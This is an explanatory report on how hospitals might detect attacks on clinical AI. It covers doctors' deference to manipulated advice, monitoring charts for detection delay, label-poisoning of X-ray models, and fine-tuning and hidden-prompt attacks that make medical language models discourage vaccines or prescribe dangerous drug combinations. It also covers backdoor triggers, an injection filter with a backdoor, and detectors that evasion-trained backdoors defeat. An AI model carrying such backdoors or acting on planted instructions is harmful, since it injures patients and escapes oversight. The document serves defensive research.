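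Doctors could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, although seeing the AI's answer first led to better final diagnoses and next steps. The trial included no planted errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians it assisted. Following the AI more closely is usually a good idea under those conditions, so the trial is weak evidence about how doctors respond to manipulated advice.

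It did reveal a drawback of giving the AI the doctor's opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI was given them first, and 3% of the time when it was not. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found a similar influence in more recent models. A malicious system could also use the doctor's opinion to prepare an argument against it.

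Hospitals could avoid both problems by storing the doctor's first judgement where the model cannot read it. The record would then show when a doctor revised that judgement after consulting the AI. Everett and colleagues measured such changes and found that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. If many doctors at a hospital switched to the same unusual treatment, the pattern could expose an attack that none of them had suspected.

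### Would doctors do better or worse in a hospital?

Yesil (2026) points out in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* that Barrit and colleagues used simulated cases and deliberate steering, so their experiment does not show that everyday tools are malicious. No patient depended on the physicians' decisions, and if some physicians were less careful than they would be at work, which is possible, the experiment would overstate the danger. Time pressure on a ward could instead make the danger greater than the experiment suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but did seem to make it more severe.

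The physicians also had only written cases, according to Hudes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, so they could not examine the patient, repeat a test or notice that the patient looked much better than the AI's advice implied. The result is therefore probably too pessimistic. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors' notes showed no sign that they had copied the chatbot's conclusions, though the trial did not test malicious advice. A more realistic test could borrow the design of *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, in which physicians examined a mannequin while an experimenter played the nurse.

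Colleagues would probably help catch harmful advice, because a nurse or pharmacist may object to an order that the doctor has accepted. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse who objected when an AI alert led to an order for fluids for a patient with damaged kidneys. The nurse met resistance until a physician overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment. As this case shows, colleagues can also add to the pressure to accept an error. Legal worries could add to that pressure. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers have found that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

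Studying a single specialty could bias the result in either direction. Decisions in neurocritical care are urgent and uncertain, so doctors might more easily notice an error elsewhere, such as a plainly wrong dose of a common drug. But the participants were working within their own field. A family doctor who asks an AI about an unfamiliar disease knows less and is therefore less able to challenge the answer.

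A real attacker could also manipulate only one answer in a thousand, which would give each doctor far fewer clues than the experiment did. Long experience with a system might make doctors more alert to patterns in its answers, but Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Commercial manipulation may be even harder to notice, because the promoted drug can be a reasonable choice. Inc. Russia describes an experiment in which researchers at the Mount Sinai medical school in New York showed 12 language models drug advertisements before asking them to choose a treatment. The advertisements raised the share of answers recommending the promoted drug from 35% to 47.6%, mostly without departing from clinical guidelines. A doctor checking a single answer for medical errors might therefore find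 nothing wrong.

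## How long can an attack run before a hospital's results reveal it?

If neither the software nor the doctor catches a manipulated output, the remaining evidence is what happens to patients afterwards: deaths, second clots, cancers that someone finds too late. By then the harm has begun, and it grows with every day the attack continues:

patients harmed = patients per day × share manipulated × share of those harmed × days undetected

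Suppose a system handles 200 patients a day, an attack changes the output for 1% of them, and half of those patients come to harm (invented figures). The attack then harms 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 patient a day, or 180 patients over 180 days.

The formula assumes that the attack runs at a steady rate and affects a different patient each time. Under those assumptions, an attacker who manipulates a tenth as many outputs each month for ten times as long does the same damage but leaves far less evidence of the attack in each month's results.

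### Reversible and irreversible harm

The formula also counts all harm equally, even though some can be reversed. If a family doctor notices after three days that the discharge summary left out a blood thinner, the patient can restart the drug, probably without lasting harm, but if the patient has already had a second clot in the lung, restarting the drug can't undo it. A missed cancer falls between these cases because doctors can still treat it, though perhaps at a later stage.

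For some conditions, an attack can harm patients within hours. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of methods for auditing medical prediction models, cites research on septic shock in which each hour's delay in effective treatment was associated with an average drop in survival of about 7.6%. A review of monthly results would come too late to help a patient whose sepsis the system had missed, and could only protect later patients.

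Stopping the attack also leaves its earlier outputs in place. In the example, the system has produced 360 manipulated outputs by day 180. Half have harmed someone, and the other 180 still may. A family doctor may have copied a false medication list into a referral letter, and a specialist may have copied it from there. According to *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, in the newsletter rationals, the invented diabetes diagnosis that led to a screening invitation in London was easy to trace because the record clearly marked it as AI-generated. That mark may be lost when someone retypes the text into another letter.

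False entries can outlast the model that wrote them. Abtahi and colleagues point out that hospitals may use their accumulated records to train later models, including a new version of the one that wrote the false notes. To clean up after an attack, a hospital therefore needs a list of every output the system produced during the attack and a way to find copies of them.

### Causing underdiagnosis in one group

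An attacker can make the harm harder to see by concentrating it on one group of patients. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed how this could work with a model that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used a public collection of 26,684 labeled images. In one group at a time, they changed between 5% and 100% of the pneumonia training labels to "no finding" and left the images alone. They repeated this for 17 groups defined by sex, age or both, and tested the resulting models against correct labels.

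The researchers mainly measured the missed-case rate, the share of patients with the disease whom the model fails to flag (100% minus sensitivity). They scored each group's vulnerability by how steeply the gap between its missed-case rate and the overall rate rose as they changed more labels. Among the age groups, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable, with a score of 3.85, and those aged 40 to 60 were the least, with 0.94. The order was the same for two other model designs. Only 6% of the training images came from patients under 20.

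When the researchers changed 75% of the pneumonia labels for patients under 20, the model missed significantly more cases in that group. Its overall performance did not change significantly, and neither did the group's AUROC, a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A developer who relied on AUROC would have missed the attack even after checking the under-20s separately.

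Comparing under-20s with other patients could also fail to reveal the attack. The model's missed-case rate for under-20s was still 4 percentage points below its overall rate when half of the labels were changed, but 5 points above it when 75% were changed. Somewhere in between, the two rates would have been equal, and a check for unequal treatment would have found nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the model's past or expected performance on young patients would have revealed the attack.

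Changing 75% of a group's pneumonia labels cuts its recorded rate of pneumonia to a quarter of the true rate. A radiologist who reread a sample of the X-rays would have a good chance of noticing, so the paper's subtitle goes too far in calling these attacks undetectable. But that check has to happen before training, and a hospital that buys the finished model may never see the labels.

The hospital could test the model on its own patients, and Kulkarni and colleagues' results suggest that the bias would appear there too. Models trained on false labels for women also did worse on women in two outside collections of 191,023 and 230,711 X-rays. The researchers could not check this for the youngest group because those collections contain no children.

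*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) later clarified when such an attack stays confined to its target. The researchers mislabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group across several datasets. The model did significantly worse on that group only if it could readily tell the group's images from the others. Otherwise it learned the correct rule from the other groups' labels and applied it to the mislabelled group too. A hospital could use this to decide which groups to watch most closely.

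The groups can be defined by equipment rather than demographics. In a mammogram experiment in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), the mislabelled group consisted of images from one manufacturer's machines. The paper also considers validation data that contain the same false labels. Developers use validation data to set the model's alarm threshold, so they would be tuning the model to match the attacker's labels.

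One possible defence is to remove the information that identifies the targeted group. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), researchers changed the lung cancer labels for one sex and measured the equalized-odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between the sexes in sensitivity and false-positive rate. It rose close to its maximum of 1 in an ordinary model but never exceeded 0.046 after they removed demographic information from the numerical summaries of the scans. A small difference means that the model's error rates are similar for men and women, but they could still be high for both. If the attack does harm both sexes, the hospital's overall results are more likely to reveal it.

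### Why the overall figure hardly moves

Suppose that a model's sensitivity is 90% for everyone, and an attack reduces it to 50% in a group that accounts for 5% of the disease cases. The overall sensitivity becomes 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the numbers would be:

| | Patients with the disease | Missed before the attack | Missed during the attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
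| Targeted group | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 120 |

A smaller hospital might see only 200 such patients in a year. It would expect the model to miss about 20 of them, and chance alone could move that number up or down by about 4. The attack adds 4 missed cases, so the yearly total would still look normal. Among the ten patients in the targeted group, however, the hospital would expect one missed case and find about five. Chance would produce a result that bad only about once in 600 times.

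Monitoring by subgroup therefore makes the attack much easier to see, but it also raises more false alarms. A hospital that tested 17 separate groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 58% chance of at least one in each round. Small groups also produce unreliable figures. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used more than 217,000 mammograms, but only 19 of the positive ones came from American Indian and Alaska Native women. A normal result in such a group may mean only that the group was too small to show a problem. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest gap the test could have detected alongside every such result.

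The hospital also has to guess which groups matter. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) had a program form the groups instead. They used 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects enlarged hearts. The program grouped similar test images, taking the model's predictions into account. The model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded characteristics such as age and sex, but from 10% to 98% across the program's 15 groups.

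The method explains some of that spread. One group consisted largely of images the model had classified as positive, so its sensitivity was bound to be high. But two other groups with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 percentage points, and nothing in the records explained why. One of the program's worst-performing groups contained many patients with pacemakers. If an attacker targeted those patients, a hospital that compared results only by age, sex and ethnicity could easily miss the attack.

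### Adding up small changes

A small rise in missed cases may not stand out in any one month but may become clear over several. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a way of adding up such changes. In the form that Kundu and colleagues use, adapted here to missed cases, the calculation is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is this month's missed-case rate, μ is the normal rate, and k is an allowance for small fluctuations. Sₜ is the running total, which starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long run of good months can't cancel out a later bad one. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, h. Suppose that the normal rate is 10%, the allowance is 5 points, the threshold is 20, and an attack begins in month 4:

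| Month | Missed-case rate | Calculation | Running total |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 8% | 0 + 8 − 15 = −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 0 + 18 − 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 3 + 10 − 15 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 24% | 0 + 24 − 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 20% | 9 + 20 − 15 | 14 |
| 6 | 16% | 14 + 16 − 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 28% | 15 + 28 − 15 | 28 (alarm) |

A rule that raised an alarm only when a month exceeded 30% would have missed this attack. The chart would have caught it in month 5 instead of month 7 with a threshold of 10, but a threshold of 2 would have caused a false alarm in month 2, before the attack began.

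A hospital can also update the chart after every patient. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, describe a version for outcomes such as death. If 1% of patients normally die and the chart is set to detect a doubling of that rate, each death adds about 0.68 to a running total and each survivor subtracts about 0.01. With an alarm threshold of 3.5, six deaths in quick succession would trigger the alarm. This chart gives a false alarm about once every 14,000 patients. On average, it needs 750 patients to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, and 320 to detect a rise to 3%.

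A hospital that sees 200 patients a day would see 750 in less than four days. But if the attack affects only a group that makes up 5% of patients, 750 of them take 75 days to arrive. If the outcome is death within 90 days, as in Neuburger and colleagues' example of bowel cancer surgery, the alarm comes around day 165. By then the hospital has seen 1,650 patients from the group, and 16 or 17 more of them will die than normally would. Nine of those extra deaths are among patients who arrived during the 90-day wait for results.

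Roy and colleagues measured the trade between speed and false alarms in simulated data. They monitored the gap in a model's error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with public insurance or none, and introduced a lasting change in each of 48 runs:

| Alarm threshold | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 41 of 48 | about 1,800 patients | 59 |
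| Medium | 40 of 48 | about 3,000 patients | 27 |
| High | 38 of 48 | about 3,400 patients | 11 |

The averages leave out the changes that the chart never detected, so they make a high threshold look better than it is. The results also depended heavily on which of three simulated patient populations Roy and colleagues tested. At the medium threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one population and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A threshold that a supplier tuned at one hospital may therefore work badly at another.

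Such a chart might have exposed deliberate harm by Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered his patients. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a CUSUM of his patients' deaths could in theory have raised an alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. He had killed 64 of the confirmed victims by then and went on to kill the other 151. But nobody could have drawn the chart at the time, because data on death rates among family doctors' patients were not available.

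When researchers later tried the method on 1,009 family doctors, 12 of them set off the alarm, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. One alarm in 12 was real, a positive predictive value of 8%. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts to decide where to investigate, not as proof of wrongdoing.

### Innocent explanations

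Someone investigating an alarm about a clinical AI system will usually find a plausible innocent explanation. One is that medical models often serve some groups worse than others. Roy and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray models that missed disease most often in patients who belonged to several disadvantaged groups at once, even when overall AUROC was above 0.90. If an attacker caused the same pattern, a hospital might classify it as a fairness problem and never look for tampering. Abtahi and colleagues build one of their scenarios around this confusion.

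Another possible cause of a decline is drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice change. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, cites a study that found some deterioration over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The study covered several fields, so the figure can't be used to predict the rate in hospital systems, but it does show that decline is common. An investigator who attributes a decline to drift will probably be right most of the time.

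The timing of a drop in accuracy may help show whether the cause is a change at the hospital or a change in the model. A new scanner or a shift in the patient population can be dated and should leave traces in the data the model receives. If accuracy falls right after a model update while the patients and equipment stay the same, the update is the more likely cause. The hospital can then run the previous version on the same cases and compare the answers. Even a clear difference would not show whether someone planted the fault or introduced it by mistake.

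Mistaking an attack for drift can also lead to the wrong remedy. The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but if those data contain the attacker's false labels, the model will learn the same fault again. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause first and retraining only if that would help.

If the attacker poisoned the model before the hospital began using it, the hospital's results may show no decline. A CUSUM chart detects changes from the normal rate, and a hospital that calculates the normal rate from the model's first few months will include the attack's effects in that rate. The hospital needs a standard that doesn't depend on the model, such as radiologists' results on similar patients. Investigators faced the same problem with Shipman, and compared the death certificates he signed with those signed by other local doctors.

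### Waiting for the true diagnosis

All of these methods require someone to find out which patients the model misdiagnosed. When a model misses a case of pneumonia, the hospital's data at first list the patient as healthy. The hospital discovers the error if the patient returns or another doctor rereads the X-ray, but not if the patient goes to a different hospital. Missed diagnoses are therefore least likely to appear in the hospital's figures when patients have poor access to follow-up care.

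*Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after its introduction, notes that outcome data are often late or incomplete, and that use of the system can itself influence them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patient stays healthy and the correct prediction looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate the more infections it helps prevent. This could also hide an attack meant to sell more of the drug, because people flagged for no reason would stay healthy too and look like patients the drug had protected.

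A hospital could avoid this distortion by withholding the model's output for a random selection of patients and tracking their outcomes. But once the model is part of normal care, those patients might receive worse treatment.

Rereading a random sample is less troubling for images. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, which would end the usual audits of disagreements between readers. The paper suggests that radiologists report some of the cleared X-rays anyway. If a system wrongly cleared 2 of 200 X-rays a day, rereading 10 a day would turn up one error every ten days on average. Staff would learn of the error when they reread the X-ray, without waiting for the patient to fall ill. They would find an attack on a small group of patients sooner if they drew more of the sample from small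 groups.

Waiting for incident reports is much less promising. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had AI added in 2021. The US Food and Drug Administration received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in roughly the three years before the change and at least 100 afterwards, including reports of at least ten injured patients by November 2025. Nobody alleges an attack, and the system's current owner says there is no credible evidence of any link to the AI. The agency's reports are not designed to establish causes, so four years of them have not settled whether the software was at fault.

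Automatic monitoring can also miss deliberate wrongdoing for months. According to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, a nurse repeatedly took leftover painkillers at a hospital that used AI software to detect such thefts. The software raised no alarm, and the thefts were discovered after colleagues noticed him slurring his words. The nurse had not tampered with the software, and one expert wondered whether the hospital had been using it incorrectly.

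### Is 6 to 12 months a realistic estimate?

The most specific published estimates of detection delay come from Abtahi and colleagues, who constructed eight scenarios of data poisoning and judged how long each would take to discover. Seven of them are:

| Scenario | Estimated delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An insider poisons a hospital's X-ray model | 6 to 12 months | Medium |
| An insider poisons the feedback used to train a clinical language model | 6 to 12 months | Medium |
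| An insider manipulates a system that schedules operations | 3 to 6 months | Medium |
| One hospital poisons a model that many hospitals train together | More than a year | Medium |
| Someone poisons a model at the supplier | More than a year | Medium |
| Fake patients plant false histories in the records | More than a year, or never | Low |
| An insider manipulates data for allocating donor organs | 3 to 5 years | Low |

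These figures are expert judgements about invented cases. No hospital has reported an attack of this kind from which anyone could measure the delay, and Abtahi and colleagues do not rate any of their scenarios as high confidence. Their figures also vary within the paper. They usually give 6 to 12 months, but they give 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass standard validation, and they write in their conclusion that delays often exceed a year or two.

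The reasons behind the estimates are more convincing than the numbers. The organ scenario takes longest to detect because the United States does only about 40,000 transplants a year and the consequences of a poor match may take years to appear. Few patients and late outcomes also produced the 165-day delay in the CUSUM example. That result is close to the lower end of the 6-to-12-month range, but it rests on invented figures too. It also assumes that the hospital was already monitoring the right group, and detection could take far longer if it wasn't.

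In the supplier scenario, Abtahi and colleagues imagine a poisoned model reaching 50 to 200 institutions at once. This would multiply the harm, but the hospitals could also detect the attack sooner if they could combine their results, which privacy law can make difficult. Fifty hospitals of the size in the example would together see 750 patients from the targeted group in a day and a half, compared with 75 days for one hospital. Nearly all of the remaining delay would be the 90-day wait to learn which patients had died.

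## Can a tampered model be found before it is put to use?

If a hospital finds tampering before it puts a model into use, it can learn of the problem without any patient being harmed. But *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, which deals with health systems, warns that attackers design this kind of tampering so that standard tests can't distinguish a compromised model from a sound one.

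### A poisoned model that passes its exams

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They took 1,200 discharge notes of intensive care patients from an American hospital and asked models whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine to each patient (prevention), which examinations to order (diagnosis) and which drug to give (treatment). The attacker aimed to make the models discourage vaccination, order unnecessary scans and prescribe ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

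In the fine-tuning attack, they trained each model on 1,000 of the notes, paired with harmful answers, and tested it on the other 200. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the same notes with ordinary answers. The models were three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and six open ones, including the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B and the medical model PMC-LLaMA 13B. Two of them gave these recommendations:

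| Share of patients | GPT-4o, clean training | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean training | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

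The pattern was similar on patient summaries from published case reports. Hidden instructions in the prompt had much the same effect without any training, cutting GPT-4's vaccine recommendations from 100% to 4%. A hospital can find such instructions by reading the system prompt, if the supplier discloses it.

The poisoned versions of GPT-4o still did well on medical exams. On MedQA, a set of licensing questions, the version that discouraged vaccination scored 78.9%, compared with 81.9% for its clean counterpart, and the version that ordered needless scans scored slightly higher than its counterpart. The largest drop in nine comparisons was on PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, where the version that prescribed the dangerous combination scored 61.2%, compared with 67.7% after clean training. But one of the other clean versions scored only 61.6%, so a score of 61.2% would not have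 given a buyer reason to suspect tampering.

These exams missed the tampering because they barely tested the behaviour the attacker had changed. Testing the model on ten of the patient notes would probably have revealed it, because the clean GPT-4o would have recommended the vaccine to all or nearly all ten patients, and the poisoned one to about two. A low recommendation rate doesn't prove an attack, since the rates for untampered models ranged from 8% (Llama 2 70B) to 100% (GPT-4). But a hospital doesn't need to know why a model advises most patients against a vaccine before rejecting it.

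In Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the setting "somewhat artificial" and argued that nobody runs this risk without malicious prompts or fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues replied that users may believe they have an untouched model when someone has already manipulated it. Another reviewer doubted that an attacker could swap a whole training set, and they answered that the attacker could fine-tune a model elsewhere and distribute it. Both replies are convincing about how an attacker could gain access, but they don't settle whether a real attacker would build a model that gives bad advice to most patients, which is about the easiest kind to catch.

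### A single false fact

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes a much narrower change. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table, in which the name of a drug retrieves what the model has learned about it. The researchers altered about 1.1% of the weights, all in one such layer, to replace one association with another, so that the model would, for example, present insulin as a treatment for low blood sugar instead of high. They tried this with 1,025 medical facts on models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

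The false facts persisted when the researchers rephrased the question, and the models used them in longer explanations. A general measure of how well a model predicts text did not change. A hospital would therefore have to ask about the affected drug to discover the edit, and a test that covered 1,000 drugs could still miss a false dose for a drug it left out.

Measuring the quality of a model's writing doesn't reliably reveal tampering. Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, fine-tuned a small medical model on breast cancer notes and poisoned it to promote particular drugs. Standard scores for fluency, coherence and similarity to a reference answer did not distinguish its answers from those of the clean model. Direct edits to the weights, like those of Han and colleagues, did produce somewhat clumsier text.

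### How many poisoned examples does an attack need?

A large amount of poison is easier to detect than a small amount, but published results seem to conflict on how much an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked for every size of model, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

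Yang and colleagues found instead that the effect grew with the share of poisoned examples. It levelled off only at around 75% for CT scans and X-rays, and kept growing for vaccination and ultrasound.

A third experiment helps to explain the difference. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to recognise prompt injections and added examples in which a trigger phrase made an injection count as harmless. Twenty-five planted examples on top of 546 clean ones were enough for the trigger to work every time. (The result is also a warning to hospitals that download such a filter, because a backdoor in it would let the attacker's text through.)

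| | Task | Stage of training | Trigger | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Produce gibberish | Pre-training | Yes | 250 documents, whatever the amount of clean data |
| Souly and colleagues | Comply with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | Yes | Depends on the number, hardly on the share |
| Lelle | Pass an injection as harmless | Fine-tuning | Yes | 25 examples, about 4% |
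| Yang and colleagues | Give harmful medical advice | Fine-tuning | No | A large share, around 75% for some tasks |

The trigger is a better explanation than the stage of training. The stage can't be the main reason, because Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 training letters have summaries that leave out the patient's blood thinner. If nothing distinguishes those letters, the examples contradict each other, and the model will tend to leave the drug out about a quarter of the time. If all 250 contain the same odd phrase, the examples no longer conflict, so the model can learn to include the drug normally and omit it after the phrase. Adding more clean letters does little to weaken the link between the phrase and the omission.

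In the chest X-ray experiments, the only trigger was the patient's group, and the attacker also had to change a large share of that group's labels. A small share of all the training data can still be a large share of the data on one subject. This may be how Alber and colleagues made a model's medical text more harmful by corrupting 0.001% of its training tokens.

Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that complex medical tasks need more poisoned examples than simple ones. This may be part of the reason. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and left open whether harder ones need more. They also didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors survive the later stages of training, and further training on clean data did weaken one of them. An experiment that planted the same medical advice with and without a trigger could separate the two explanations, but none seems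 to have been published.

For now, Abtahi and colleagues' figure of 100 to 500 poisoned samples, regardless of dataset size, is best read as applying to backdoors. It fits less well with their opening example, in which 250 images among a million make a model miss lung cancers in certain demographic groups without any trigger. That attack would probably work only if the data already contained few cancers from those groups.

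An attack without a trigger needs many poisoned examples and shows up when someone tests the right task. A few hundred examples may be enough if the attacker uses a trigger, and ordinary tests are then unlikely to reveal the attack. If the trigger occurs in one letter in 10,000, a test on 500 letters has only a 5% chance of including it.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Yang and colleagues propose two signs of tampering that don't depend on knowing what the attacker wanted. The first is unusually large weights. Developers often fine-tune a model by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter, which they can distribute as a separate file. The maximum norm of a table of weights W is its largest entry, ignoring plus and minus signs:

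‖W‖∞ = max |wᵢⱼ|

The maximum norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, so for 0.02, −0.07 and 0.01 it is 0.07. In adapters for Llama 3.3 70B, the maximum norms tended to be larger after training with 50% poisoned examples than after clean training, and larger still with 100%.

A norm of 0.07 can't be interpreted by itself, because different training data or a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) could also produce it. The investigator needs to compare it with the norm of a clean model trained in the same way on a similar task. One reviewer objected that the values for clean and poisoned adapters were too similar to act on, and recommended removing the analysis. Yang and colleagues kept it but acknowledge that a baseline is needed.

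A second sign of tampering is an answer that changes when someone paraphrases the question. This check proved unreliable because it worked much less well on Llama than on GPT-4o and nearly stopped working when the attacker included paraphrased questions in the training data.

Later work supports the reviewer's doubts about size. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested several measures on adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The overall size of the weight changes had an average AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Measures of how concentrated the changes were did better, at 0.75 to 0.83, perhaps because a backdoor is one simple rule, and learning it changes the weights in only a few directions.

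Their detector combined 20 such numbers and correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 poisoned test adapters for each of the three models. With no misses among 50 poisoned adapters, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. The detector also needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model for training, and the test attacks used the same two triggers as the training attacks. The results are therefore little evidence that it would detect an unfamiliar backdoor, or one made by an attacker who knows the method.

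Model size is another obstacle. Lelle found a measure that perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 for a 7-billion-weight model from the same family. In the larger model, the random starting values used in training affected the measure more than the number of poisoned examples did. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US government research programme on backdoors, likewise concludes that models are growing faster than defences, and that detectors are extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

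The most informative of these methods names the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computes for each of about 50,000 tokens how strongly the changes from fine-tuning act on it. Taken alone, these scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same original model tends to favour the same tokens whether or not there is a backdoor. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned models:

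z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

In an invented example, a common word scores 40 in the suspect model, and its average in clean models is 39 with a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 0.5. The trigger word scores only 9, but its average in clean models is 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 6 and it moves to the top of the list.

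The highest-scoring word was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. An investigator could then add that word to a few test letters and see how the model responds. But Khilar also tested an attack designed to evade the method, training eight models with two different triggers so that the trigger's score stayed low. The method failed to identify the trigger in any of them, although all eight backdoors worked every time and the models remained just as accurate on ordinary questions. The method is also untested on models with much more than a billion weights.

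No inspection of weights can guarantee that a model has not been tampered with. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain simpler networks and under common cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no practical inspection would find. An attacker who must install a backdoor through training data has less control over the weights, and there is a theoretical argument that any backdoor simple enough to learn from examples can also be reconstructed. If that argument holds, inspection is more promising against poisoned data than against a malicious developer.

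### Searching for the trigger by running the model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs neither a clean model nor a guess at the trigger. It relies on three observations about backdoored models:

1. They tend to reproduce fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects such memorised text and picks out suspicious pieces.
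2. When the trigger is present, the model's attention (the calculation that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token) concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the text, and the output becomes much more predictable. The scanner tries the pieces and looks for these changes.
3. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

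The scanner produces a ranked list of likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, a sensitivity of 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a false-positive rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

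The restriction to fixed outputs seriously limits the scanner's use in medicine, because a model that repeats one sentence after its trigger is easier to recognise than one that writes a normal, varied summary but leaves out a single drug. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models. Microsoft presents the scanner as one of several defences.

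Even a rough idea of what triggers a backdoor could help investigators. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts related to the trigger. For a backdoor that responded to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method produced suggestions such as role-play as an archaic character. None of its suggestions set off the backdoor, but they would have narrowed an investigator's search. In a hospital, a comparable lead might be that the trigger is connected to letters from one particular clinic.

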